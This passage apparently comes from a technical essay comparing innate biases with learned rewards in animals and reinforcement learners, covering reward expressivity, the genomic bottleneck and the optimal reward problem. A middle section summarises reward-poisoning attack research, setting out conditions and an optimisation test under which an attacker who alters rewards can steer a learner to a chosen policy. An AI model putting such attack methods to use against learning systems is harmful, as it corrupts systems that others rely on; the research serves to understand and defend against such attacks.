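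If the choice of hand has no effect on where the monkey goes next, the two consistent policies cannot both earn more than the mixed ones, even if they are allowed to earn slightly different amounts. Each policy's total is then the reward earned on the ground plus the reward earned in the branches. Right–right and left–left together include the reward for each hand in each place exactly once, and so do right–left and left–right, so the two pairs have the same combined total.

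A history-dependent reward solves the problem by giving 1 for using the same hand as last time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show how general this solution is. They start from preferences over entire histories and assume the standard axioms of rational choice, which guarantee that each history can be assigned a number u measuring how good it is. If each event's reward is the amount it adds to u, the rewards telescope, as in the proof about potentials, and their total is the value of the whole history. The reward function may, however, have to depend on everything that has happened so far.

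Bowling and colleagues also found exactly when a reward doesn't need that memory. What happens first can add a fixed amount to the value of what follows and scale that value by a factor between 0 and 1, but it must not reverse any preference about what follows. The monkey breaks this condition because it should prefer whichever hand it just used, so starting with the other hand reverses its preference.

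The axioms themselves exclude some goals, including a limit on average risk like the one Hamidi and Deacon describe. Suppose a foraging animal may run an average risk of at most 10 per cent of meeting a predator. A rich site offers 6 units of food at a risk of 20 per cent, a poor site offers 2 units at 10 per cent, and staying at home offers nothing at no risk. Going to the rich site every day breaks the limit, so the animal prefers the poor site. But if a coin toss keeps it at home on half of all days, the rich site gives 3 units on average at a risk of 10 per cent and the poor site only 1 unit at 5 per cent, so the animal prefers the rich site. The axiom of independence forbids this reversal, so the animal's goal cannot be represented as maximising the expected sum of any reward, even one that depends on history. A suitable reward could still produce the resulting behaviour in a learner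 that chooses at random, by the method of Wu and colleagues.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markovian reward to express several further kinds of task, for which Abel and colleagues had given only counterexamples. Failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in worlds with about four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share of such sets grew as the policies in a set became less alike.

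These results only modestly limit the reduction of innate biases to reward, because an individual animal has one policy at a time and the matching construction can always reward that policy. The theorem matters for a bias that leaves something open, such as a tendency to settle on one hand without any preference as to which. Making one monkey right-handed and another left-handed would take a different environment reward for each. A single innate reward for the whole species would have to depend on history.

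Another of their examples concerns a state that the learner never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state earn the same reward, so no choice of reward can make one better than the other from the learner's starting point. Bowling and colleagues regard this as harmless because the two policies lead to identical histories, but the difference matters when comparing animals in new situations. If a predator arrives for the first time, an animal with an innate response to it will show that response, while an animal that relied on being rewarded for the response will have had no chance to learn it.

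### Finding the reward

A suitable reward may exist but be hard to find. In a finite world, Abel and colleagues' method can efficiently decide whether a task has an environment reward, and construct one if it does. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) looks for the smallest change to an existing reward that keeps a learner from taking certain forbidden actions. It proves that finding even a roughly smallest change is NP-hard, which means that probably no efficient method works in every case. Forcing one particular policy is much easier, but the number of permitted policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Twenty states with two permitted actions in each give more than a million policies. If actions have no effect on what happens next, this difficulty disappears because each state can be treated as a separate problem.

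Agents also learned faster from the tailor-made rewards. In a small grid with a goal and a fire, where about a third of moves slipped sideways, Abel and colleagues compared a reward computed from two very cautious policies with the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. Q-learning soon found one of the two policies under the computed reward but never matched either perfectly under the usual one. The researchers expected the difference in speed because the computed reward already contained so much knowledge about how to behave.

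### How long the description of a reward must be

*Description length* gives this kind of content a measure. The description length K(x) of an object x is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that produces it. Let π be the target policy and R the reward that pays for matching it. A program for R needs a program for π plus a short instruction to pay 1 for a match, so

K(R) ≤ K(π) + c

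where c is a small constant that does not depend on the policy. The reverse also holds, because anyone who has R can recover π by checking which action pays 1 in each state. The reward and the policy therefore contain the same information, apart from a constant. Replacing the bias with this reward moves the specification to another place in the animal without making it any shorter.

The simulating reward needs a description of an entire biased learner. The animal is itself a learner, so much of that description already exists, and the extra length is again roughly that of the bias. But the animal would also need to run a second learner inside its reward system, and it would be simpler to connect that learner directly to the muscles.

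Other rewards can be far shorter than the behaviour they produce. A squirrel's hunger takes much less space to describe than everything a squirrel does with nuts. In principle one can compute the best policy from the reward together with a full description of the world, so

K(π) ≤ K(R) + K(world) + c′

This assumes a single best policy, or a rule for choosing among several. The world can supply the information that the reward leaves out, but the animal gets it only through experience. A short reward therefore requires less innate information but more learning time. That trade-off does not work for a behaviour that has to be right the first time, like the gazelle's flight from the lion.

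A reward may differ little from an attention bias, as the rewarded infant and the wired infant show. An image of only 20 by 20 black or white dots can take 2⁴⁰⁰ forms, a number with 121 digits. Neither infant could store a response to each form, so both need a compact face detector, which probably accounts for most of the description in both designs. The wired infant also needs an innate map from the position of a face to the eye movement that brings it into view, which the rewarded infant can learn if it has time.

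### Why the length matters to an animal

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) puts the human genome at about 10⁹ bits, while a full list of the connections in the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, one of the paper's authors, calls this mismatch the *genomic bottleneck*. Because of it, the human genome has to contain rules for growing connections rather than a list of them. The worm *C. elegans* doesn't face this limit. It has 302 neurons, and a table of all possible connections between them needs about 90,000 bits, which would fit easily in a genome that can hold up to 200 million.

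Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much behaviour can pass through such a bottleneck by using a small artificial network, the "genome", to generate the connections of a much larger one, the "brain". Each neuron in the brain has a binary label. The genome network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The brain trains on a task for a few steps, the genome network learns to approximate the resulting connections, and the brain starts again from that approximation. The researchers measured how well a freshly generated brain performs before any training of its own.

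| Task | Connections in the "brain" | Compression | Performance before practice | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 600,000 | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% after full training, 10% by chance |
| The same | 600,000 | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | as above |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% after full training, 10% by chance |
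| BeamRider, a video game | 3.3 million | about 3,500-fold | close to the trained score | the trained score is about double the untrained one |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | – | 4.9-fold | close to the trained score | untrained, it flails in place |

A short genome can therefore specify much ready-made behaviour, although how short it can be depends heavily on the task. The method passes what a brain has learned back to its genome, which real inheritance does not do, and Shuvaev and colleagues call this biologically unrealistic. The conclusion about length still holds, because it requires only that a short working genome exists, however it was found.

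In BeamRider, a reward seems to take much less information to specify than wiring because the game itself detects when the player has hit a ship and reports the points. The reward is then just the score, whereas the compressed genome for the game still has some 900 parameters. As Singh and colleagues pointed out, all of an animal's reward signals arise inside it, so its genome must also encode the detector.

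On the photograph task, the compressed networks started at a higher level but then improved at the same pace as an ordinary network that had reached that level by practice. On handwritten digits, scrambling the generated connections removed this head start entirely, yet the network still learned much faster than one with the usual random connections. The overall mix of strong and weak connections therefore affected learning even without any knowledge of digits.

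In HalfCheetah, networks given the same reward for forward speed learned to move in different ways. Those that started from random connections often tumbled on their heads or slid along upside down, which could earn about as much reward as running. Those that came from a compressed genome ran normally. When the experimenters raised gravity by half, the compressed networks adapted within several hundred attempts, while fully trained but uncompressed networks took much longer. The initial wiring had settled how the networks moved, which the reward left open, and its effect also showed when conditions changed. A more detailed reward might have ruled out tumbling too, but it would have had to include a description of tumbling. The result comes from only four training runs.

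### Rewards for things the animal has yet to learn about

A face detector can work directly on signals from the eye, but much of what people care about, such as death, family or being cheated, has no simple sensory pattern to detect. Some AI alignment researchers argue that the genome cannot directly specify a reward or a bias for things like these. The concepts form during life, probably in the cortex, and the genome does not fix in advance which neurons will represent them. Similarly, before a neural network is trained, programmers cannot write code that will later find the network's concept of a tree and use it to count the trees the network has detected.

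The researchers argue that a concept need not form in a predictable region of the brain, citing people blind from birth, whose brains divide up their functions quite differently. A circuit that detected the concept of a person only in its usual place would miss it in them, yet blind people care about other people.

If this argument is right, it counts equally against rewards and attention biases. A circuit that rewards the animal for thinking about its family has to find the same neurons as a circuit that draws its attention to such thoughts. The argument gives reason to expect that both will mostly depend on things simple detectors can pick up, but no reason to expect evolution to have used one rather than the other.

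Critics reply that the genome can reach learned concepts indirectly. A crude detector that usually coincides with the right thing early in life can train a more refined one. In a young chick, for example, a circuit that responds to large moving objects nearby will mostly respond to the mother. The genome might also specify a few typical examples and have the brain find the neurons that respond most strongly to all of them. Or it might rely on signals from the body. Circuits for hunger, pain and alarm are older than the cortex, and a cortex that learns to predict their signals connects its own concepts to them. Defenders of the argument accept that some of this happens but doubt that it extends to abstract concepts. They say that proposals for detecting something like cheating tend to fail when someone tries to specify them in detail.

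Other critics think "directly specify" has no definite meaning until one fixes an encoding, the procedure that turns the specification into the thing specified. With a suitable procedure, any string of bits can specify anything, because the procedure can contain the missing information. A single bit could specify a complete face detector if development built one in every animal and the bit only switched it on. These critics suggest asking instead how much must be added to the genome to produce a given feature of the brain, or whether genetic or environmental changes alter that feature more easily.

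Requiring the learner to stay the same provides an encoding for comparing a reward with an attention bias. With the rest of the animal fixed, one can count the extra bits needed to add each. Both take few bits if development reliably puts the concept in a known place, since each then needs only a connection from that place, and many bits if it does not. In either case, the two counts differ by at most the length of whatever lies between the detector and its effect, such as the map of eye movements, which must be built into an infant with a wired-in bias but can be learned by a rewarded one.

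## Which behaviours can a given architecture not learn from any reward?

In a finite world, every policy that picks one action per state is the best policy under some reward. This result assumes that the learner can tell all the states apart and rank the actions in each state in any order. A learner that lacks either ability has limits that no reward can remove, and two short proofs identify them. Both proofs hold the learner fixed and concern its final behaviour, so they establish more than the earlier point that no reward can direct an infant's first glance.

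### Two places that look the same

The survey *Reinforcement Learning*, by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), describes a robot that has to get from an office to a printer. On the way it may end up in either of two places that both look to it like "hall" but call for different moves. Suppose the robot has no memory and chooses its action from its current observation alone. The proof that it can't act correctly in both places has four steps:

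1. The robot's policy assigns an action, or odds for each action, to every observation.
2. The two halls produce the same observation.
3. The policy therefore assigns the same action, or the same odds, to both halls.
4. A reward affects behaviour only by changing the policy, and the first three steps apply equally to the changed policy.

Basing the reward on which hall the robot is really in makes no difference, because the robot receives only a number after it has acted and has nowhere to store what that number implies about its location.

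This matters for any innate bias that supplies a distinction. Suppose a chick has an inborn detector that separates hawks from doves overhead, and hides only from hawks. Without the detector, the two birds look alike. We could try to restore the behaviour with a penalty of 1 for hiding from a dove and 20 for not hiding from a hawk. If one bird in ten is a hawk, always hiding brings an average penalty of 0.9 per bird and never hiding brings 2, so the chick learns to hide from every bird. If the penalty for not hiding from a hawk is only 5, never hiding brings an average penalty of 0.5, so the chick learns never to hide. Changing the penalties can change which mistake the chick makes, but it can't make the chick hide only from hawks, because the chick can't tell the two birds apart.

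Acting at random can reduce the problem. If a wrong turn in the hall only bumps the robot into a wall, a robot that always turns left stays stuck in one of the halls, whereas one that tosses a coin gets out of either in two tries on average. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) shows that, whatever the reward, such a learner needs only a limited amount of randomness, and that the limit depends on how much different states look alike.

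The proof applies to the learner's policy at one moment. If the reward keeps overturning the learner's estimates between one hall and the next, the learner may act differently in the two halls, because the estimates serve as a crude memory. Once the estimates settle, this is no longer possible.

### An action that is the average of two others

A learner may be able to tell its options apart but unable to learn every possible ranking of them. Many learners represent each action by a few numbers, called *features*, and calculate its value as a weighted sum of them. Learning changes the weights but not the features.

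Suppose an infant can look at three spots. The first feature is the spot's position (−1 for left, 0 for centre, 1 for right) and the second is its brightness, which is 2 everywhere. The centre then has features (0, 2), the right (1, 2) and the left (−1, 2). With weights w₁ and w₂, their values are

centre: 2w₂  right: 2w₂ + w₁  left: 2w₂ − w₁

If w₁ is positive, the right has the highest value, and if it is negative, the left does. If it is zero, all three tie. The centre can never have the highest value alone, because its features are the average of the features of the other two. Its value is therefore the average of their values, which can't exceed both.

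A reward for looking at the centre can therefore raise the value of the sides just as much. Suppose the infant gets a reward of 1 for the centre and nothing for the sides, and tries all three equally often. The weights that best fit these rewards are w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1/6, which give every spot a value of one third. Increasing the reward to 100 gives every spot a value of 33.3. If the infant chooses each spot with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, no weights make it look at the centre more than a third of the time. A reflex that returns the eyes to the centre can, so for this infant the reflex doesn't reduce to any reward, even at the level of final behaviour.

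The same holds for a weighted average of any number of actions. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) searched 7 language models and 143 translation models for words that the models can never rank first for this reason. The models use between 256 and 1,024 features to score vocabularies of up to hundreds of thousands of words. Thirteen of the translation models had such words, which were mostly rare or garbled fragments. With hundreds of features, few options are weighted averages of others. Training had also shaped these models' word vectors, whereas the infant's features are fixed.

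A learner that makes sequences of choices can also fail to learn a policy that it can represent. *ConQUR* (2020) repeats an example by Lu and colleagues in which the best policy takes the second of two actions in every state, but no weights on the given features give that action the highest estimated value in every state. The best policy that the learner can represent earns 0.5, but Q-learning settles on one that earns 0.3. This happens because the states share weights, so raising the estimate for an action in one state lowers the estimate for the action that should follow it. No reward can teach this learner to take the second action in every state, but a different reward might lead it to the policy that earns 0.5.

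### Rewards that must be cheap

Security researchers have worked out in detail what rewards can do to a learner with fixed features. They consider an attacker who intercepts the reward and alters it so that the learner comes to prefer an action the attacker has chosen. Someone who wants to replace a bias with a reward is in a similar position, since both can change the reward but not the learner. But the attacker also wants to change the reward as little as possible.

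Wang, Xu and Wang found in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (2021) that such an attacker cannot reach some targets. In a *bandit* problem, a learner chooses repeatedly among the same options, with no changing state. In a *linear* bandit, each option's average reward is a weighted sum of its features, and the learner has to discover the weights. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the learner chooses the target in nearly every round while the total change in reward grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average change per round must shrink towards zero.

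Their example is the same as the infant's three spots, except that the centre is dimmer, with features (0, 1). The right and left still have features (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The true weights are (1, 1), so the average reward is 1 for the centre, 3 for the right and 1 for the left. The attacker wants the learner to choose the centre.

If the attack succeeds, the learner looks at the centre almost all the time, and the attacker can alter hardly any of those rewards. The learner therefore learns that the centre's reward is about 1. Since the centre's only non-zero feature is a brightness of 1, the weight on brightness must be about 1. The sides are twice as bright, so with a weight of α on position, their estimated values are about 2 + α and 2 − α. These average about 2, so at least one side has a higher estimated value than the centre whatever α is. This contradicts the assumption that the learner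 keeps choosing the centre.

The limit here is how much the attacker must change the rewards. With weights of (0, −1) the centre is worth −1 and each side −2, so the centre is best. An attacker can teach those weights by penalising brightness, but must then change the centre's reward from 1 to −1 in every round. Over 10,000 rounds of looking at the centre, the changes total 20,000. In the earlier example, where the centre had features (0, 2), no amount of change would have been enough. Wang and colleagues' practical attack checks for both obstacles. It first tests whether any weights make the target the best option, and later whether any do so without changing the target's own reward.

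The left-hand spot protects the learner. Without it, the attacker could lower the rewards for looking right to match weights of (−2, 1), which give the right a value of 0 and leave the centre at 1. In general, Wang and colleagues search for weights of limited size that keep the target's reward unchanged and put every other option below it by the largest possible margin. An attacker can succeed with little tampering exactly when that margin is positive. For the three spots, it is at most −1. If every option has a separate feature, the margin can always be positive, because the attacker can lower each rival's value without affecting the target's.

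An attacker who alters a learner's rewards may face a limit on the total change, but an animal's innate reward system does not. It can reward every glance for a lifetime, so such a limit doesn't by itself show that a bias is more than a reward. The limit does matter if the reward that replaces the bias must leave other rewards intact, for instance if the animal must still value milk correctly once it behaves as the biased animal does. An extra reward that stops mattering once the animal behaves this way requires only a small total change in Wang and colleagues' sense, but with shared features such a reward may not exist.

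Limits on the size of rewards can have a similar effect even in a learner that stores every value separately. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, studied attackers who alter rewards to teach a learner a target policy. They proved that some policies cannot be taught this way if every reward must lie between 0 and 1 and the attacker cannot change the rewards for the actions the target policy prescribes. Suppose an animal forages for two steps at a time, and at each step it can stay at its current site or move to the other one. Staying earns 0.2 a step at the poor site and 0.9 at the rich one. The target policy is to stay at the starting site. Even if moving earns nothing, an animal that starts at the poor site gets 0.9 by moving and then staying at the rich site, but only 0.4 by staying at the poor site for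 both steps. A penalty of −1 for moving would keep it there, and Rangi and colleagues show that attacks on reward always succeed when rewards are unbounded. A reward of 1 for staying and 0 for moving at both sites would also work and is within the permitted range, but it would change the rewards for staying, which the attacker is not allowed to do.

### Testing whole policies

Animals mostly face sequences of choices, in which one action affects what is available next. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the result for bandits to *linear Markov decision processes*, in which the rewards and the probabilities of reaching each next state are both linear in the features of the current state and action. The value of an action, including later rewards, is then linear in the same features.

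Their test takes a target policy and looks for new reward weights, one set for each step of an episode, that give the largest margin ε under three conditions:

- In every state that the target policy visits, its action has a value at least ε higher than any other action.
- The target policy's own actions pay what they paid before.
- The weights stay below a fixed size.

This is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves reliably. If the largest ε is positive, an attacker can make any learner whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero adopt the target policy, with total tampering that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If the largest ε is zero or negative, at least one standard learning algorithm resists every attack limited to that rate of tampering. When episodes have a single step, the test is the same as the one for bandits.

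Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on four standard tasks. Since few realistic tasks are linear, they used a method that learns features under which a task is approximately linear. The learned features differ from run to run, so the same task passed the test on some runs and failed it on others. They collected 100 passing runs and 100 failing runs for each task, attacked the learner for up to 20,000 episodes, and checked whether it adopted the target behaviour.

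| Task | Target behaviour | Learned it, where the test predicted success | Did not learn it, where the test predicted failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Run backwards | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | Climb the opposite hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | Hold at 90 degrees | 97% | 93% |
| FrozenLake, a grid with a goal | Stay away from the goal | 98% | 93% |

Within each row, the task and the target are the same and only the learned features differ. How a learner represents its world can therefore determine whether a modest change in reward redirects it. A separate check on small artificial worlds supports this. Even small random errors in the features often reversed the test's result, while errors in the transition probabilities never did. Large errors in the reward weights mattered mainly in borderline cases, where 60 per cent of the results stayed the same.

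These experiments don't show that any of the behaviours is unlearnable. The researchers produced the target policies by training learners on altered rewards, such as one for running backwards, so a freely chosen reward could teach the behaviours, at least to a learner with suitable features. The failures in the table come from attacks that had to leave the target's own rewards unchanged.

### Removing an option instead of rewarding another

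A bias can also work by removing an option, as a reflex does when it acts before the animal can do anything else. Computer scientists have used models from behavioural economics to compare removing options with rewarding people for ignoring them. These models describe planners with *present bias*, who give immediate costs more weight than later ones. In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) proved that for some tasks, removing options gets a planner who expects to remain biased to finish, when no division of the same total reward among the steps does.

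Suppose someone will get a reward worth 17 units of effort for finishing a report, and immediate effort feels twice as great as it is. Outlining takes 3 units. Drafting takes 3 if done at once or 4 if put off until tomorrow, and waiting takes none. Revising takes 8.

After the outline, drafting at once feels like 2 × 3 + 8 = 14, while waiting feels like 0 + 4 + 8 = 12, so the writer will wait. The writer foresees this at the start, when the whole job feels like 2 × 3 + 0 + 4 + 8 = 18. This is more than the reward of 17, so the writer never starts the report. If waiting is impossible, the job feels like 2 × 3 + 3 + 8 = 17 at the start, which equals the reward, so the writer starts. Drafting then feels like 14 and revising like 16, both less than the reward, so the writer finishes.

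Giving part of the reward earlier doesn't help. Revising feels like 16, so at least 16 of the reward has to come at the end, or the writer will give up before revising. That leaves 1 to reward drafting immediately, but overcoming the temptation to wait takes 2. Rewarding the outline wouldn't help either, because the total reward of 17 is less than the 18 that the job feels like at the start.

In this case, one more unit of reward would solve the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that dividing up the reward always requires at least as much total reward as removing options. They also built tasks in which it requires nearly twice as much, and left open whether the gap can be larger.

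In the example, a penalty of slightly more than 1 for waiting would be enough, because the penalty is immediate and so feels doubled. The writer would never incur it. *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Albers and Kraft, 2017) shows that, for planners who don't foresee their own bias, a penalty larger than the final reward can reproduce the effect of removing any option. Well-placed penalties can also work with a smaller final reward than removal needs. The advantage of removing options therefore depends on a rule that rewards must be positive and add up to a fixed total. This makes it weaker evidence against reduction than the proofs about look-alike states and averaged features, which hold for rewards of any size or sign.

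### Does a richer architecture remove the limits?

One could reply that these obstacles arise only in very limited learners. A robot that remembered its last few moves could tell the two halls apart. If the centre looked brighter to the infant than the sides, with features (0, 3) instead of (0, 2), the infant could learn to prefer it. With a reward of 1 for the centre and all three spots tried equally often, the best-fitting weights would give the centre a value of about 0.53 and each side about 0.35.

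The reply is correct about the behaviour, but both remedies change the learner. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) notes that one can treat a policy with limited memory as a memoryless policy in a world whose state includes an external memory. This is mathematically convenient, but the learner must still receive the contents of that memory as a new input. Similarly, a chick that loses its hawk detector but gets a new feature that separates hawks from doves has only regained the distinction through another input.

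A richer architecture also does not guarantee that the learner will acquire what it can now represent. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that two features are enough for a language model to rank any word first, however large its vocabulary, if its output vectors can be placed freely. They then trained a network with 576 features on an artificial language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. With 16,384 symbols, a sample from the trained network repeated its symbol correctly throughout. With 131,072, no learning rate they tried worked, although each symbol appeared about 300 times in the training data. Corrections from all the possible outputs have to pass back through the 576 features, and most of the information is lost in the process. This network learned from correct answers, which give a learner more information than a reward does.

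The reply is stronger against applying the proofs to real animals. A chick without its detector may still see well enough to learn the difference between a hawk and a dove. If so, the two birds don't look the same to it, and a reward could teach it to hide only from hawks, provided it survived the training. The proof about look-alike states applies only if the detector was the chick's only way to tell the birds apart. Testing this requires an experiment on the chick's vision, such as training it to choose between pictures of the two birds for food.

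## How far can a better reward make up for a limited learner?

A learner that cannot acquire one behaviour may still do well with another. A chick that can't tell hawks from doves might survive just as often as one that can if it learned to feed under bushes. Evolution or an engineer can leave the learner's limits in place and look for the reward that serves that learner best. The reward is then judged by how well the learner does in life, whether or not it behaves like an animal with the missing ability.

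### The optimal reward problem

Singh and colleagues formalised this search in 2010 as the *optimal reward problem*. They fix a learner A, a set of candidate reward functions, a range of possible worlds with a probability for each, and a *fitness function* F that gives a score to a whole life. In biology the score might be the number of offspring. The optimal reward r* is the candidate that gives the learner the highest average score:

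r* = argmax_r E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of A's life with reward r in a randomly drawn world, E is the average over worlds and lives, and argmax picks the r with the highest average. The learner adjusts its behaviour to r alone and never receives F. One natural candidate for r is the *fitness reward*, which is given directly for fitness, for example 1 per meal if fitness is the number of meals.

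*Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) lists two general results. First, as long as the fitness reward is among the candidates, the best candidate never does worse on average than the fitness reward, by the definition of a maximum. Second, the best candidate can do better only if the learner is limited, because a learner without limits would find the fittest possible behaviour from the fitness reward alone. Any gain from a different reward must therefore come from making up for a limit, such as a short life, a poor memory or shallow planning.

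### Opening boxes before there is food

In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, the learner is limited by a short life. The world is a 6 by 6 grid divided into four rooms, with boxes in two of the four corners. The boxes stay in place during a life but may be in different corners in the next one, so there are six possible worlds. A closed box contains food. When the learner opens a box, it is half-open for one step, during which the learner can eat, and then fully open, and the food escapes. An open box closes with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Fitness is the number of meals.

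The learner uses tabular Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99. Its reward may depend on whether it is hungry and on the state of both boxes, but not on its location. Singh and colleagues tried about 54,000 such reward functions under two conditions. In the first, the learner lived for 10,000 steps and food was available throughout. In the second, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half.

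| Situation | Food all life: best reward | Food all life: best fitness reward | Food in second half: best reward | Food in second half: best fitness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
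| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The best reward produced more meals than the best fitness reward in both conditions. When food was always available, it was positive for opening a box as well as for eating. When food came late, it gave a hungry learner −0.01 for opening a box and −0.05 for anything else. This still favored opening boxes, because only the difference of 0.04 matters: adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the best policy when the learner's life isn't divided into separate runs.

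During the foodless half, the fitness reward is −0.01 at every step. The estimates for all actions drift towards −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1, so the learner finds out nothing about which actions will be useful. Under the best reward, it learns where the boxes are in its own world and how to get to them, so it can eat as soon as food appears. This reward specifies that boxes are worth opening, which is true in all six worlds, but it contains no locations. The learner's value estimates encode the route.

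Part of the reward has the same effect as starting with higher value estimates. By Wiewiora's theorem, a reward of −0.05 at every step is equivalent to raising all the initial estimates by 5, which keeps the learner trying new things. The best fitness reward also gives a negative value for hunger, and it did much better than a fitness reward that gave zero for hunger, at least when food was always available. Adding a reward for opening boxes improved results further.

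The learner with the best reward ran back and forth between the boxes, which took fewer than the ten steps a box needs on average to close. The learner with the fitness reward mostly waited beside one box. Some other rewards kept both boxes open even more of the time, but at the expense of eating. (The comparison is slightly looser than the same-learner condition requires, because Singh and colleagues chose the best learning rate and amount of random exploration separately for each reward.)

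### A bird that cannot remember where it has looked

The second experiment limits memory. A simulated bird lives on a 3 by 3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the right-hand end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see a worm only when they are on the same square. It builds a model of the world by counting what followed each action in each state, and plans ahead without limit. But it treats what it sees as the whole state, so it keeps no record of the corridors it has already checked.

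Each candidate reward combined a term for eating with a term worth 1 − 1/c for taking an action that the bird last took in the same state c steps ago. The second term is 0 for an immediate repetition, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Average worms in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness reward | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| No reward, so random actions | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
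| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird with the fitness reward typically eats one worm and then gets stuck, because its model predicts food where the bird has found food before. That spot will stay empty until the bird eats somewhere else, but the model estimates the chance of food there as the share of past visits that were successful. This estimate is a half after one success and one failure, a third after a second failure, and never reaches zero. The model predicts no food in the other corridors, where the bird has never found any. Acting at random does better because it takes the bird elsewhere. With the best reward, a corridor becomes more attractive the longer the bird neglects it, so the bird keeps searching all the corridors systematically.

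This is a history-dependent reward, and c is a record of the past that the bird's own state lacks. The result is consistent with the earlier proof that no reward can teach a memoryless robot to act differently in two halls that look the same, because the robot receives each reward only after it has acted. The bird looks up the current reward for every action in every state while it plans, so information about the past reaches it before it acts. On a strict reading of the same-learner condition, the reward function has given the bird an extra input.

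Even so, the reward did not fully replace memory. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) reports that, in longer runs in the same world, a bird with the best reward ate 0.075 worms per step. This was about 65 per cent of the 0.115 eaten by a bird that remembered which corridors it had checked and planned accordingly.

### Why potential-based shaping could not do this

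A potential-based shaping reward would have left the bird stuck. The bird computes the best policy for the world its model describes, and the 1999 theorem holds for any such world, even if the model is mistaken. Adding any potential over the states the bird can tell apart therefore doesn't change its choices. The successful reward had to change which policy was best under the bird's model.

In the boxes world, shaping could at most help temporarily, because the head start it gives fades with experience. Singh and colleagues point out that a shaping reward for handling boxes would be useful only if its effect lasted until food appeared, and the effect could fade during the 10,000 steps without food.

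Shaping can nevertheless change the behaviour of a planner that looks only a few steps ahead. A chess program, for example, stops its search at some depth and scores the positions there with a built-in estimate L(s), called a *leaf-evaluation heuristic*. Suppose a planner that looks d steps ahead has no such estimate but receives a shaping reward with L as its potential. The shaping rewards telescope, adding γᵈL(s_d) − L(s₀) to the total for each sequence of moves. L(s₀) is the same for every sequence, so the planner ranks them exactly as if it had scored the final positions with L.

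*Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) showed that in many planners every leaf-evaluation heuristic has an equivalent reward, but not every reward has an equivalent heuristic. If an animal plans like one of these planners, its built-in sense of which situations are promising is therefore another bias that reduces exactly to a reward.

### The best reward depends on the learner

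In another version of the worm world, Sorg and colleagues let the bird see the worm but limited how far ahead it could plan. A bird that did not plan at all acted at random under any reward, and a bird that planned eight steps ahead already acted perfectly with the fitness reward. Between these extremes, the reward for actions not taken recently helped a great deal, at some depths at least as much as planning two steps further. They conjecture that other kinds of limit would show the same pattern, with the largest gains at intermediate levels.

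*The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg's 2011 doctoral dissertation, shows how far the best reward can depart from fitness. A Q-learner moves around a grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. Eating a worm adds 0.04 to its fitness and eating a fish adds 1, but the learner must carry a worm across the grid without eating it to catch a fish. Sorg searched for the best reward separately for lifespans from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

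The learner needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. If its life lasts between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it has too little time left to benefit from fishing, so the best reward heavily penalises eating fish, even though a fish adds 25 times as much fitness as a worm. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward instead penalises eating worms, which keeps the learner from consuming its bait. With the best version of the fitness reward, the learner takes up fishing only once its lifespan reaches 40,000 steps. If the learner acts at random more often, carrying a worm all the way to the fish becomes harder, and fishing becomes worthwhile only at longer lifespans.

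A reward of this kind can't be read as a description of what is good for the animal. The penalty on fish exists only because this learner is slow and short-lived, so it isn't evidence that fish are harmful.

### Who pays for the search

These comparisons leave out the work of finding the reward. Bratman and colleagues therefore distinguish two claims. *Weak mitigation* means that some reward makes a limited learner do better than the fitness reward would. *Strong mitigation* means that a learner does better by spending some of its own limited computing time looking for a good reward than by spending all of it planning with the fitness reward.

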